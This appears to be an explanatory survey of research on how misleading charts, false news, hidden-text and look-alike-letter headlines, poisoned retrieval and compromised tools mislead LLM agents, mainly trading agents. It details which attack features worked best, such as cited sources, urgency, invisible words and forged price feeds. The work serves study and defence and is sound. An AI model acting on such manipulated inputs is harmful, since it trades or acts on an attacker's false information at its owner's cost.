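None of these experiments tested whether an AI agent would approve a loan or pay an invoice based on a forged document. The benchmarks measure whether a detector flags an image or finds the altered area. Ren and colleagues recorded their reviewers' notes but no lending decisions, and they warn against assuming that a lender would have approved the documents that passed. The invoice experiment by Pintore and colleagues ended with the model's answer, before any payment.

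A detection rate is a poor substitute for that missing measurement. The models in *GPT4o-Receipt* had instructions to look for signs of forgery. An agent whose task is to read the total and pay it may never add up the items, even if its model could easily do so. An agent might also reject a forged application for an unrelated reason, such as a low income.

How often a flag is wrong also depends on how common forgeries are. Three-quarters of the receipts in Zhang and colleagues' test were fake, but suppose a company receives 10,000 receipts and only 100 are fake. At the rates in the table above, Claude would catch about 97 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 693 genuine receipts, so roughly seven of every eight flags would be wrong. Gemini would catch about 81 and wrongly flag about 228. An agent that rejected every flagged receipt would refuse hundreds of honest claims, and an agent that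 passed them to staff would need staff who check more than how the receipt looks.

To measure how a forgery affects an agent's decision, researchers could compare its decisions on a genuine application and a forged version of it. They would also need to vary the agent's instructions, since an agent told to verify a balance may behave differently from one told only to process the file.

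## How do altered charts mislead AI models?

A chart can mislead an AI model even when every figure in it is correct, because the model may judge the data by the shape of the drawing instead of the numbers on the axes. In most research on this problem, models answer questions about misleading charts, but a study from October 2026 records what agents do after they see one.

### False data, distorted data and altered pixels

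Someone who wants a trading agent to sell stock in Corvane, the fictional pump maker, could draw a properly designed chart of invented sales figures. Such a chart is a false claim in picture form, much like the fake panels of technical indicators that Wang and Saxena wrote as text.

They could also plot Corvane's real sales so that a small dip looks like a collapse. Comparing a chart's figures with Corvane's filings would expose the invented figures but not this kind of distortion.

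A more technical attacker could make small, hidden changes to the pixels of an accurate chart, as Pintore and colleagues did with invoices. The chart experiments described below all changed the visible design or the choice of data, so they don't test this kind of attack.

### Common distortions and the lie factor

Designers can distort true data in dozens of ways. These six are especially relevant to financial charts.

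| Distortion | What the designer does | What it could suggest about Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Cut axis | Starts the axis above zero | A small rise in revenue looks like a boom |
| Inverted axis | Puts higher values lower on the page | A rising share price looks like a falling one |
| Uneven intervals | Gives equal space to unequal amounts or periods | Steady growth seems to speed up |
| Double axes | Plots two lines on different scales | Debt seems to overtake revenue, though it is far smaller |
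| Selective time window | Leaves out part of the period | A normal winter dip looks like a lasting decline |
| 3D effects | Uses perspective, which enlarges whatever is in front | A minor product line looks like the largest |

A cut axis can make growth look larger than it is. Suppose Corvane's revenue rises from $100 million to $104 million, and the axis of a bar chart starts at $98 million. The first bar is 2 units tall and the second is 6, so the second bar is three times as tall although revenue grew by only 4%.

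The American statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure of this exaggeration, the lie factor:

lie factor = change shown in the graphic ÷ change in the data.

The bars grow from 2 units to 6, an increase of 200%. The lie factor is therefore 200% ÷ 4% = 50, whereas an accurate chart would have a lie factor of 1.

For a bar chart, the lie factor depends only on the first value, v, and the point where the axis starts, a:

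lie factor = v ÷ (v − a).

If the first value is $100 million, an axis that starts at $50 million gives a lie factor of 2, and one that starts at $90 million gives a lie factor of 10. The exaggeration grows quickly as the start of the axis approaches the first value.

The lie factor doesn't capture every distortion. A bar chart can have a lie factor of exactly 1 and still mislead by showing a selective time window.

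The numbers on the revenue chart's axis are correct. A model that reads the two values from the axis will calculate a 4% rise, but one that compares the bars' heights will conclude that revenue tripled. Researchers have tried to find out which method models tend to use.

### How earlier models scored

The first large tests covered models that are now old. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 with questions about 143 misleading charts, covering 17 kinds of distortion. The models answered 26.4% correctly on average, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. They scored about 24 percentage points higher on a separate set of 124 honest charts.

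Part of that gap could come from differences between the two sets of charts. But one group of 56 questions came with both an honest and a misleading chart of the same data. With the misleading chart, GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell from 64.3% to 23.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 62.5% to 37.5%.

People also find such charts difficult. In earlier studies that used two of the same collections, people's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% on one and from 89% to 49% on the other. They were still more accurate than the average model, but people and models didn't always struggle most with the same distortions. Double axes misled people more. They answered 16.1% of those questions correctly, compared with 35.5% for the models.

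The models did somewhat better on real charts from the web, averaging 34.7%, and prior knowledge may be one reason. Tonglet and colleagues chose 22 questions that general knowledge could answer and gave them to GPT-4o without the charts. It answered half of them correctly. Such knowledge is little use to a trading agent, which mostly needs figures published after its model's training ended.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test, Misleading ChartQA, with 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 kinds of distortion. Of the 16 models tested on a sample of 605 questions, the best, InternVL2.5-78B, answered 47.95% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

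Each question in Misleading ChartQA included a wrong answer that the distortion suggested. This shows whether a model was misled as intended or simply failed to read the chart. When an axis ran in an unusual direction, the models chose the suggested wrong answer 66.9% of the time and another wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. When the chart showed only selected data, they chose the suggested answer 52.2% of the time. Misleading ChartQA doesn't include undistorted versions of its charts, so it can't show how many of these questions the models would have answered correctly without the distortion.

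### What newer models get wrong

Newer models read honest charts very well. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Claude's real score was probably higher, because the grading program sometimes marked its long explanations wrong. All three did better than the public had on most of the original test's questions.

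Newer models have improved less on misleading charts. In a small follow-up by Tonglet and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions about misleading charts correctly. That was well above the older models' average but far below its own score of 89.5% on honest charts.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, measured the effect of each distortion more precisely. They drew 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight kinds of distortion. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, and the question was the same. The model answered on a seven-point scale, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". If G is the correct answer, O the answer for the honest chart and M the answer for the misleading one, then

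Deception Score = average of (|M − G| − |O − G|).

Suppose the correct answer is 6, a moderate increase. If a model answers 6 for the honest chart and 2 for the misleading one, its error grows by 4 for that pair. The score averages these changes across pairs, so zero means the distortion caused no extra error on average. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Distortion | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B |
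|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Cut axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Double axes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3D effects | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

An inverted axis was by far the most harmful of these four distortions for most models. It would also matter most to a trading agent, because it can make a rise look like a fall. The cut axis had a much smaller effect and barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perspective can still mislead models, despite the near-zero scores for 3D effects. Mahbub and colleagues asked for rough ratings, but when Tonglet and colleagues asked models to rank the parts of a 3D chart by size, most of the 19 models got every question wrong.

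The three models that Seto and colleagues tested were unreliable at finding faults in charts, even when given a list of possible faults with definitions and asked which ones each chart contained. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. All three also reported faults in charts that the researchers had corrected. Across the 285 corrected charts, Claude reported 250 faults, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, or between about one and two per chart. The most commonly reported fault was that the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion. Still, an agent that ignored every chart with a reported fault could ignore many honest ones.

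### When an agent acts on the chart

In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether misreading a chart changes what an agent does. They built 140 office tasks on simulated websites. In each task, an agent opened a page with a chart, chose an option on a form and submitted it. For example, it might have to select the region with the highest figure for priority review. Each task had an honest and a misleading version that differed only in the chart.

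The researchers ran 13 agents, each built on a different model. On average, the agents completed 77.4% of the tasks correctly with the honest chart and 43.2% with the misleading one. The table shows the four models that did best with misleading charts.

| Model | Correct with honest charts | Correct with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
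| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% |

In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the honest chart and failed with the misleading one, while the reverse happened in only about 67. Li and colleagues ran each version of a task once per model, so some of the difference could be chance, but chance alone would produce changes in both directions about equally often. In 616 of the 689 failures, the agent submitted the action that the distortion suggested, rather than choosing an irrelevant action or running out of time.

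Agents that did well with honest charts were no more likely to resist misleading ones. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the honest charts but completed only 36.4% of the tasks with misleading ones.

Some agents corrected themselves. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to choose a city's largest source of water. It first selected groundwater, which had the tallest bar. It then listed the printed values, 29.8% for groundwater and 41.2% for surface water, and changed its selection before submitting the form. Telling agents to check charts helped little. A general warning that the chart might be misleading raised the average success rate of six models from 40.8% to 45.6%. With more detailed instructions for checking charts, GPT-5.4 succeeded at 20 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously completed.

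The 34-point drop doesn't measure the effect of distorted axes alone, because these tasks also used other tricks. The most common trick was a misleading label or note on the chart, used in 34 of the 140 tasks, and 26 tasks used selective data.

### Extracting the numbers or redrawing the chart

One way to stop a chart's shape from misleading a model is to replace the chart with a table. Tonglet and colleagues tried this with three small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model converted the chart into a table, and a text-only model then answered the question from the table. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points, to between 39.9% and 44.1%. But mistakes in the tables reduced accuracy on charts that weren't misleading by as much as 8.5 points.

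They also had the text-only model write code to redraw the chart from the extracted table, using a program's default settings. The original model then answered from the new chart. This helped two of the three models significantly, though less than using the table alone, and caused no significant loss on honest charts.

Removing the original chart seems to have been important. Models given both the chart and the extracted table were not significantly more accurate, because they continued to rely on the image. Even a warning that named the exact distortion raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

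These gains may not carry over to stronger models. When Tonglet and colleagues tried the table method with GPT-5 mini, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on honest ones. They attribute the drop to the text-only model that answered from the table, because it reasoned less well than GPT-5 mini. They didn't test the method with a stronger text-only model.

Mahbub and colleagues had more success with a method that kept the chart. They asked a model for a structured description of the chart, including its data, axis ranges and any unusual design features, and then had the model answer using both the description and the chart. This lowered the Deception Score of eight of the ten models. GPT-4o's fell from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen model did slightly worse. GPT-4o still scored 1.35 on charts with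 an inverted axis.

Both approaches depend on extracting the right numbers, which a distortion can also prevent. Tonglet and colleagues checked the tables that one of their models, InternVL2.5-8B, extracted from misleading charts.

| Distortion | Tables extracted correctly | Would a correct table remove the distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut axis | 17 of 21 | Yes |
| Uneven intervals | 6 of 12 | Yes |
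| Inverted axis | 4 of 26 | Yes |
| 3D effects | 1 of 12 | Yes |
| Double axes | 0 of 8 | Yes |
| Selective data | 4 of 6 | No |

The model could read a value from a truncated axis by lining up the top of a bar with the scale, but with dual axes it sometimes read both lines against the same axis. Extracting the values is therefore least reliable for some of the distortions it would otherwise remove.

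Neither remedy helps when the plotted data are false. If someone invents Corvane's sales figures, even a perfect extraction produces a table of invented figures, and redrawing the chart corrects only the axis. Similarly, if the chart leaves out some quarters, the table will too. To detect either problem, an agent needs figures from another source, such as Corvane's filings. Seto and colleagues suggest using models to compare charts with their underlying data, a task that draws on the models' skill at reading values.

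### Correct figures, presented differently

The way data is presented can matter even without a chart. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied LLM agents that set a product's price in a simulated market. Each agent read recent prices and its own profits as text, then chose a price for the next round. They changed what one firm's agent read, without changing the market or telling the agent what price to set. In some runs, they changed the format of competitors' prices, for example from "1.47" to "147 cents", or the order in which the firms appeared. In others, they added a sentence of commentary.

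They measured the result by the firms' average profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what the firms would earn if each set its best price given the other's, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if they set prices together to make the most money. A score of 0 means competitive profit, and a score of 1 means monopoly profit. With the costs and demand that Lee and Park chose, a score of about −1.95 means the firms make no profit. The table shows averages over five runs of each condition in markets with two firms.

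| What the agent read | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Competitors' prices written as words | 0.68 | −0.24 | 0.58 |
| Firms listed from lowest to highest price | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Added sentence about weakening demand | −1.88 | −1.95 | −0.41 |

The added sentence eliminated almost all profit in the markets with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Only one firm's agent read the sentence, but the other firm responded to the resulting price cuts. Across the two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the targeted firm's.

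The evidence on formatting and order is much weaker. Some of the averages in the table moved noticeably, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain the changes. Among the nine open models that Lee and Park also tested, Llama 8B seemed especially sensitive to formatting, with its average score rising by 1.28. However, its score on unaltered text differed by more than this apparent effect between the main experiment (−1.19) and a later one (0.79). Some format changes also rounded the prices or revealed extra digits, so they slightly changed the data as well as its presentation.

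The evidence that the added sentence had an effect is more convincing. The sentence lowered Llama 8B's score to −3.95 in the main experiment and −3.09 in the later one, far below either starting point. Neutral sentences in the same position had no statistically significant effect in any of nine comparisons. But the added sentence falsely claimed that demand was weakening, when demand in the simulation was fixed, so this was a case of information injection and not just a different presentation of correct figures.

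### How close this comes to a trade

Tonglet, Chen, Seto, Mahbub and their colleagues measured how models answered questions about charts. Li and colleagues measured actions, but only choices on office forms. Lee and Park's agents made financial decisions, but they set product prices and read only text. None of these studies had a trading agent look at an altered price chart and place an order, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how many trades such a chart would change.

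A distorted chart can change an agent's order only if the agent receives it as an image, misreads it and gives the misreading enough weight. The 34-point drop that Li and colleagues found probably overstates the risk for an agent with several sources of information, because they designed their tasks so that the decision depended on the chart. An agent like the one Wang and Saxena built receives recent prices as numbers, so an inverted chart of Corvane's share price in a post on X would contradict numbers it already had.

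Giving a model the right numbers may not be enough, since the small models that Tonglet and colleagues tested relied on the chart even when they also had a table. An agent's software can avoid this conflict by leaving out charts of prices it already has as numbers. This is harder for charts of market share, customer complaints or pump orders, because the agent may have no other source for those figures and the chart may be the reason it considers a trade.

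## What does a trading agent do when it reads a false report?

A trading agent often changes its decision after reading a false report. In an October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena found that a simple trading agent changed its decision in 62% of runs after reading false information and in 14% after reading planted instructions. Another team measured a rate of 27% for false news about Bitcoin. The 62% and 27% rates are hard to compare because the attackers had different powers and used very different false items.

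### Earlier attacks on prices and tweets

Researchers misled trading software before it used LLMs. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues attacked three neural networks that predicted whether a share price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They added a fixed pattern of changes, about 0.02% of the share price, to the data the models received. The models then predicted a rise in over 92% of samples, including samples where they would have predicted a rise anyway. In a further test, the changes flipped 40% to 44% of predictions, compared with 16% to 18% for random changes of the same size. An attacker would need to control the price feed, for example by hacking a broker.

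*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumed an attacker who can only post on Twitter. The attack added one tweet that copied a genuine tweet with a single word replaced. This reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions that three pre-LLM models had got right, whereas changing a word at random reversed 5% to 12%. In a trading simulation with one of the models, the altered tweets cost an investor who started with $10,000 an extra $3,200 over about two years.

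Both teams used a computer search to find changes that exploited quirks in particular models. An LLM agent also reads ordinary sentences, so an attacker can simply write something false.

### Five kinds of false information

Wang and Saxena tested their GPT-4o-mini agent on 15 American stocks, including Apple, Exxon Mobil and several smaller technology companies. They wrote 25 false items, five of each kind, and gave the agent each item ten times for every stock, for a total of 3,750 runs. They used planted instructions in another 3,000 runs, and follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

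| What the agent read | Runs in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| A false factual claim, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A panel of invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A few hand-picked pieces of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that the mood around the stock has turned | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **Planted instructions** | **13.8%** |

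The average for planted instructions includes attempts to make the agent misuse its tools, but this agent has no tools. Without those attempts, the average is 16.2%, and false information worked 3.8 times as often as planted instructions, rather than 4.5 times.

The 150 clean runs showed that random variation doesn't explain these changes. But those runs contained no extra text, so they can't show whether a harmless paragraph in the same place would also have changed some decisions. A follow-up test suggests that it rarely would. When the false item named a company other than the one whose stock was being considered, the decision changed in only 7% of runs. Most of those changes involved Nvidia, and news about another large technology company may be relevant to its stock.

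The 62% figure is less precise than the number of runs suggests, because all 3,750 used market data from a single trading day. Rates for individual stocks ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider range than across the five kinds of false information. The agent's plans also depend on the day. It planned no trade in Amazon or Tesla on the date of the main test, but planned to buy both on the date of another test.

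Wang and Saxena also compared 22 faked events, using data from the next trading day. False regulatory news changed 67% of decisions on average, while vague talk about a company's prospects changed 26%. Individual events varied widely. A rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, but a supposed SEC investigation changed only 29%. Good news generally changed more decisions than bad news. For example, a false report of strong earnings changed 71%, compared with 22% for a false report of weak earnings. The agent owned no shares and mostly planned to do nothing, so good news could prompt it to buy, while bad news often gave it no reason to change its plan.

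### What the agent already planned to do

In the main test, the agent planned to buy five of the 15 stocks and do nothing with the other ten. The effect of a false item depended heavily on this plan.

| What the agent read | Agent planned to do nothing | Agent planned to buy |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | 69% | 100% |
| Invented indicators | 91% | 12% |
| All false information | 68% | 48% |

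Wang and Saxena argue that invented indicators can lead an agent to trade when it had planned not to, but can't make it drop a purchase that the real indicators support. A simpler explanation is that an agent about to buy had no reason to change its action, because Wang and Saxena wrote the panels to suggest that the price would rise. Their two most effective factual claims were bad news, which does conflict with a purchase. They could test which explanation is right by showing a panel that suggests a falling price to an agent that plans to buy. They also acknowledge that the five stocks the agent planned to buy may differ from the others in some way that affects the result.

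Some of the successful attacks on the ten stocks with a baseline of "hold" might also have led to no trade in a real account. A change from "hold" to "sell" counted as a success, but the agent owned no shares in the main test, and its instructions describe selling only as a way to close a position. Without shares, a sell order has an effect only if the account allows short selling, which means selling borrowed shares to bet on a fall. Interactive Brokers' autonomous mode, for example, doesn't allow it. This objection doesn't apply when bad news cancels a planned purchase.

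The researchers also tested agents that already owned the stock, and none of their decisions changed. These agents were going to sell anyway, so the result isn't evidence that they resisted the false report.

The effect of false reports also depended on the owner's settings. In a test on five stocks, false events changed 70% of decisions under instructions to trade aggressively, 55% at a medium setting and 28% under instructions to trade only with high confidence. The cautious setting prevented every change for the three stocks the agent had no plan to buy, but the rate was still 70% for the two it did plan to buy.

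### Named sources and urgent language

Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responded more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. They changed one feature at a time in false reports that had worked. In a false report about a chief executive's arrest, removing either the reference to a source or the signs of urgency lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the alleged event was the same. Stating that the report was unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%, and the report's length made little difference.

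The drop from 100% to 0% is limited evidence because it comes from one false report about one stock, and the agent read each version only five times. If the agent was already close to switching between two actions, any of many small edits might have changed its choice. Testing the same edits on all 15 stocks would show how general the effect is.

It can be reasonable to give more weight to a report that mentions a source. If federal investigators really have commented on an arrest, that is better evidence than an anonymous rumour. The mistake is to accept the mention of a source without checking it, and this agent couldn't check because it couldn't search the web or open another document. Genuine breaking news also cites sources and sounds urgent, so a filter based on style would block true reports as well.

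For three stocks, Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines alongside the false report, and it still changed the agent's decision every time. However, the added headlines were general market commentary, recycled from a pool of twelve, and none of them contradicted the false report. Companies often deny false reports, as Avon and Fitbit did within hours. Wang and Saxena leave for future work what the agent would do if it also read a genuine report that contradicted the false one. This is probably the most important gap in the study, because a trader who reads both has a reason to wait.

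### Other models and more realistic news feeds

In the main test, the false item appeared after the genuine news, under a marker that identified it as adversarial. A real attacker would not label a false report, so Wang and Saxena also tested four models in two ways, once with the marker and once with the false item placed first in the feed as an ordinary headline. They used 12 faked events and three stocks.

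| Model | Decision changed, item marked | Decision changed, item mixed into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item, so it would have looked immune in a test that used only marked items. The unmarked items also came first instead of last, which may explain some of the difference.

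The 46% to 72% range applies to false events that the researchers chose because they had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so a typical false report would probably work less well. The choice of stocks also matters a lot. Even these selected events changed 34% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions when marked, compared with an average of 55% for all 22 events across 15 stocks.

In a separate test, Wang and Saxena gave larger OpenAI models five of the strongest items from the main experiment: two false factual claims, a vague claim about the mood, a panel of invented indicators and a set of invented sources. All five items carried the marker, and each model read them three times for each of five stocks.

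| What the agent read | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False factual claims | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague claim about the mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Invented agreeing sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of all runs | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, but its average was about the same as GPT-4o's. It ignored the false factual claims about the two stocks in which it had no position, but for the other three, the claims reversed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs.

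Wang and Saxena infer from GPT-4o's results that a larger model can detect when invented indicators contradict the real ones. This table gives little support for that, because the drop from 20% to 0% for invented indicators is a difference of one stock out of five, and GPT-5 changed its decision more often than either of the other models. Some of GPT-5's changes may be random, since the researchers couldn't lower its randomness setting. They used the most common of three clean answers as its baseline and report no equivalent of the 150 control runs.

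GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger models were available by the time the study appeared. Wang and Saxena argue that ordinary investors would choose small, cheap models anyway, because large ones cost more and take longer, and news quickly loses its value. Cost is a good reason for someone who checks dozens of stocks a day, but speed is a weaker one. The agent in the study made one decision a day, so a minute of extra reasoning would not have delayed its trades. Someone who connects a current Claude model to a brokerage account may get quite different results, which can't be predicted from this study.

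### What happened to the money

To test how the false reports would affect an account, Wang and Saxena ran the agent over two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each order went through at the next market opening, so the agent couldn't benefit from prices it hadn't yet seen.

A single false report made little difference. At the end of the two months, the account held on average $30 more after false good news, and $125 more after false bad news, than it did without the attack. A persistent campaign had larger effects. The table shows the difference from an account that received no false reports.

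| Stock | Repeated false good news | Repeated false bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **−$309** |

The false good news made money on average because it led the agent to buy more of these shares, most of which rose during the period. Micron accounts for more than half of the total gain. In a falling market, the same purchases would have lost money. The extra purchases also made the account riskier. Its largest fall from a peak was on average 7.9 percentage points deeper than without the attack, and 16.7 points deeper for Microsoft.

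Each false report of good news led the agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, most of the $20,000 it could spend. The attacker therefore controlled what the agent bought, but not whether the purchase was profitable. To profit, the attacker would need their own money and brokerage account. Orders from one account as small as the agent's would barely move a large company's share price, though many agents buying at once might move it noticeably.

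### Headlines with changes that readers can't see

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied an attacker who can alter genuine headlines, such as a dishonest editor or someone who has broken into a publisher's systems. They built a trading system that combines a price forecast with the tone of the news. Their main model for reading headlines was FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. For each stock, the system calculates

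score = w₁ × predicted price change + w₂ × average news sentiment over seven days,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. It buys when the score is above a set threshold and bets on a fall when the score is equally far below zero. In a simulation with $1 million, ten large American stocks and 14 months of real prices and headlines, the system earned 19.22% without an attack. A version that ignored the news earned 7.9%.

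The researchers tested two kinds of alteration. In the first, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, and the system failed to match 99.1% of the altered headlines to the company. In the second, they added negative words that a web page hides from readers but not from the software. This reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines, for example from positive to negative.

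Rizvani and colleagues ran about 8,000 simulations, one for every stock and day. In each, the attacker altered only that company's headlines on that day. The look-alike letters reduced the return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and the hidden words by 3.18 points. The system still made money, so its owner might never suspect an attack.

The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 17.7 points in annual returns, but this figure is the worst result of all the simulations and covers the full 14 months. It came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, near the start of the period. Altering Nvidia's headlines with look-alike letters the next day raised the return by 4.58 points. One changed trade affects how much money is available for later trades, so a small early difference can grow in either direction. The averages are therefore a better guide to the damage than the worst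 case.

The effect also depended on which model read the headlines. The table shows how far, on average, each attack moved the 14-month return, up or down.

| Model | Return without an attack | Change from look-alike letters | Change from hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 2.6 points | 2.7 points |
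| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 points | 4.1 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often recognised the foreign letters and read the name correctly. FinBERT and FinGPT, both designed for finance, earned more without an attack but were much easier to mislead. An owner who compared models only by their returns without an attack would therefore choose one of the more vulnerable ones.

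The likelihood of such an attack depends on where the news comes from. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade. But 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news their organisations use, and the researchers consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. A trader who collects headlines directly from websites is more exposed. The researchers examined four popular programs for collecting web pages. Only one removed hidden text, and none replaced the look-alike letters by default.

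### Small changes to Bitcoin news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that rewrites its fake news in response to a trading agent's behaviour. The system starts with genuine news and makes a small change, for instance to a figure, a cause or the tone. It discards versions that differ too much from the original or that a detector flags. Each day, the trading agent searches a store of genuine and altered news, reads the best matches and decides whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin.

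Over 60 days in March and April 2023, 69% of the items that the agent retrieved were fake (the poisoning rate). The agent's action differed from its clean baseline on 16 of the 60 days, or 26.67%. The survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues instead describes the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, which is a different quantity.

Reading more false news didn't necessarily change the agent's decisions more. With fake news from an older general-purpose method, 73% of what the agent read was false, but its action changed on only nine days. Liu and colleagues conclude that a false item must be relevant to the decision, as well as easy to find, to influence the agent. The difference between the methods is seven days in one two-month period, so it may not hold for other periods or assets.

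The attack combines false news with changes to the agent's own instructions, meant to make it overconfident, for example, or especially afraid of losses. An outsider who can only publish articles couldn't make those changes. Without them, the rate was 23.33%, or 14 days, so the false news seems to account for most of the effect. But Liu and colleagues don't name the model behind the agent or report how often its decisions differ between two runs without an attack. Some of the 16 changed decisions could be random, and others could follow from earlier ones, because the agent remembers what it has read and done.

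The attack hardly affected the agent's profit, which was 22.27% with the fake news and 23.50% without it. The agent earned far more, between 39.86% and 52.73%, with fake news from the three other methods the researchers tested. Over such a short period, a misled agent can easily make a profit by luck.

### False news and false prices together

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two agent designs on one month of historical prices for about 100 large American stocks. One agent chose which tools to use and when, while the other followed a fixed sequence of steps. Each started with $5,000.

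The agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news. When the researchers replaced the news about selected companies with invented crises and breakthroughs, it earned 5.26%, less than it earned without news. Its largest holding reached 77% of the account with the false news and 80% with genuine news, so the false news didn't cause this concentration.

The agent with fixed steps earned 5.83% while reading the false news and never put more than 19% of its money in one stock. Yan and colleagues say this return is close to its clean baseline, but they don't report a clean run with genuine news, and its clean runs in their other experiments earned about 0.9%. The small holdings would limit the damage from any one false report, but the returns can't show whether the agent resisted the false news.

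In another experiment, the attacker controlled the software tools that supplied the agent with prices and social media posts. The tools showed a sudden fall in Microsoft and Apple shares, to about 60% below their true prices. The agent treated the fall as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tools showed a recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it made no trades, on the mistaken basis that it still owned nine Apple shares.

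False prices remove one of the agent's best defences. An agent that reads about a disaster at Corvane, the invented pump maker, can normally check whether the share price has moved. If the same attacker supplies both the news and the price, the two will match. But few people could carry out this attack, because it requires control of a tool that the agent's owner has chosen to connect. Yan and colleagues ignored trading costs and described single examples instead of measuring how often the attack works.

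### Why the rates differ

The results measure different things, so they don't form a ranking of attacks or agents.

| Study | What the attacker could do | Assets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Publish false text | 15 American stocks | Action or number of shares changed in 62% of runs |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one company's headlines for one day | 10 American stocks | 14-month return fell by 3.2 or 3.7 points on average |
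| Liu and colleagues | Add fake news daily, observe the agent and alter its instructions | Bitcoin | Action changed on 27% of days |
| Yan and colleagues | Replace the news the agent receives | About 100 American stocks | One-month return of 5.3% instead of 11.6% |

The attacker in the Bitcoin study had much more access than one who can only publish, yet changed fewer decisions, probably because of what the false items said. Wang and Saxena's most effective items described dramatic events, such as an arrest, that would justify an immediate trade if they were true. Liu and colleagues kept their fake news close to the original to make it hard to detect, which also limits how much it can change the case for buying or selling. A subtle falsehood may go uncorrected for longer, but neither study measured that.

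The asset matters too. Bitcoin has no chief executive, earnings or takeover offers, so many of the false events that worked on stocks have no equivalent. The agents also had different information, since Wang and Saxena's agent made each decision from scratch using one set of data, while the Bitcoin agent could draw on its memory and several retrieved articles.

An attack's success rate can depend on how success is defined, even within one study. Wang and Saxena's 62% includes decisions where only the number of shares changed, but this made little difference, because 95% of all the changed decisions they recorded involved a different action. Counting only attacks that lost the agent money would make a much bigger difference. Repeated false good news left five of their six simulated accounts better off, and most of the attacks in the Bitcoin study raised the agent's return. These attacks would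 count as failures, even though the agent had traded on false information.

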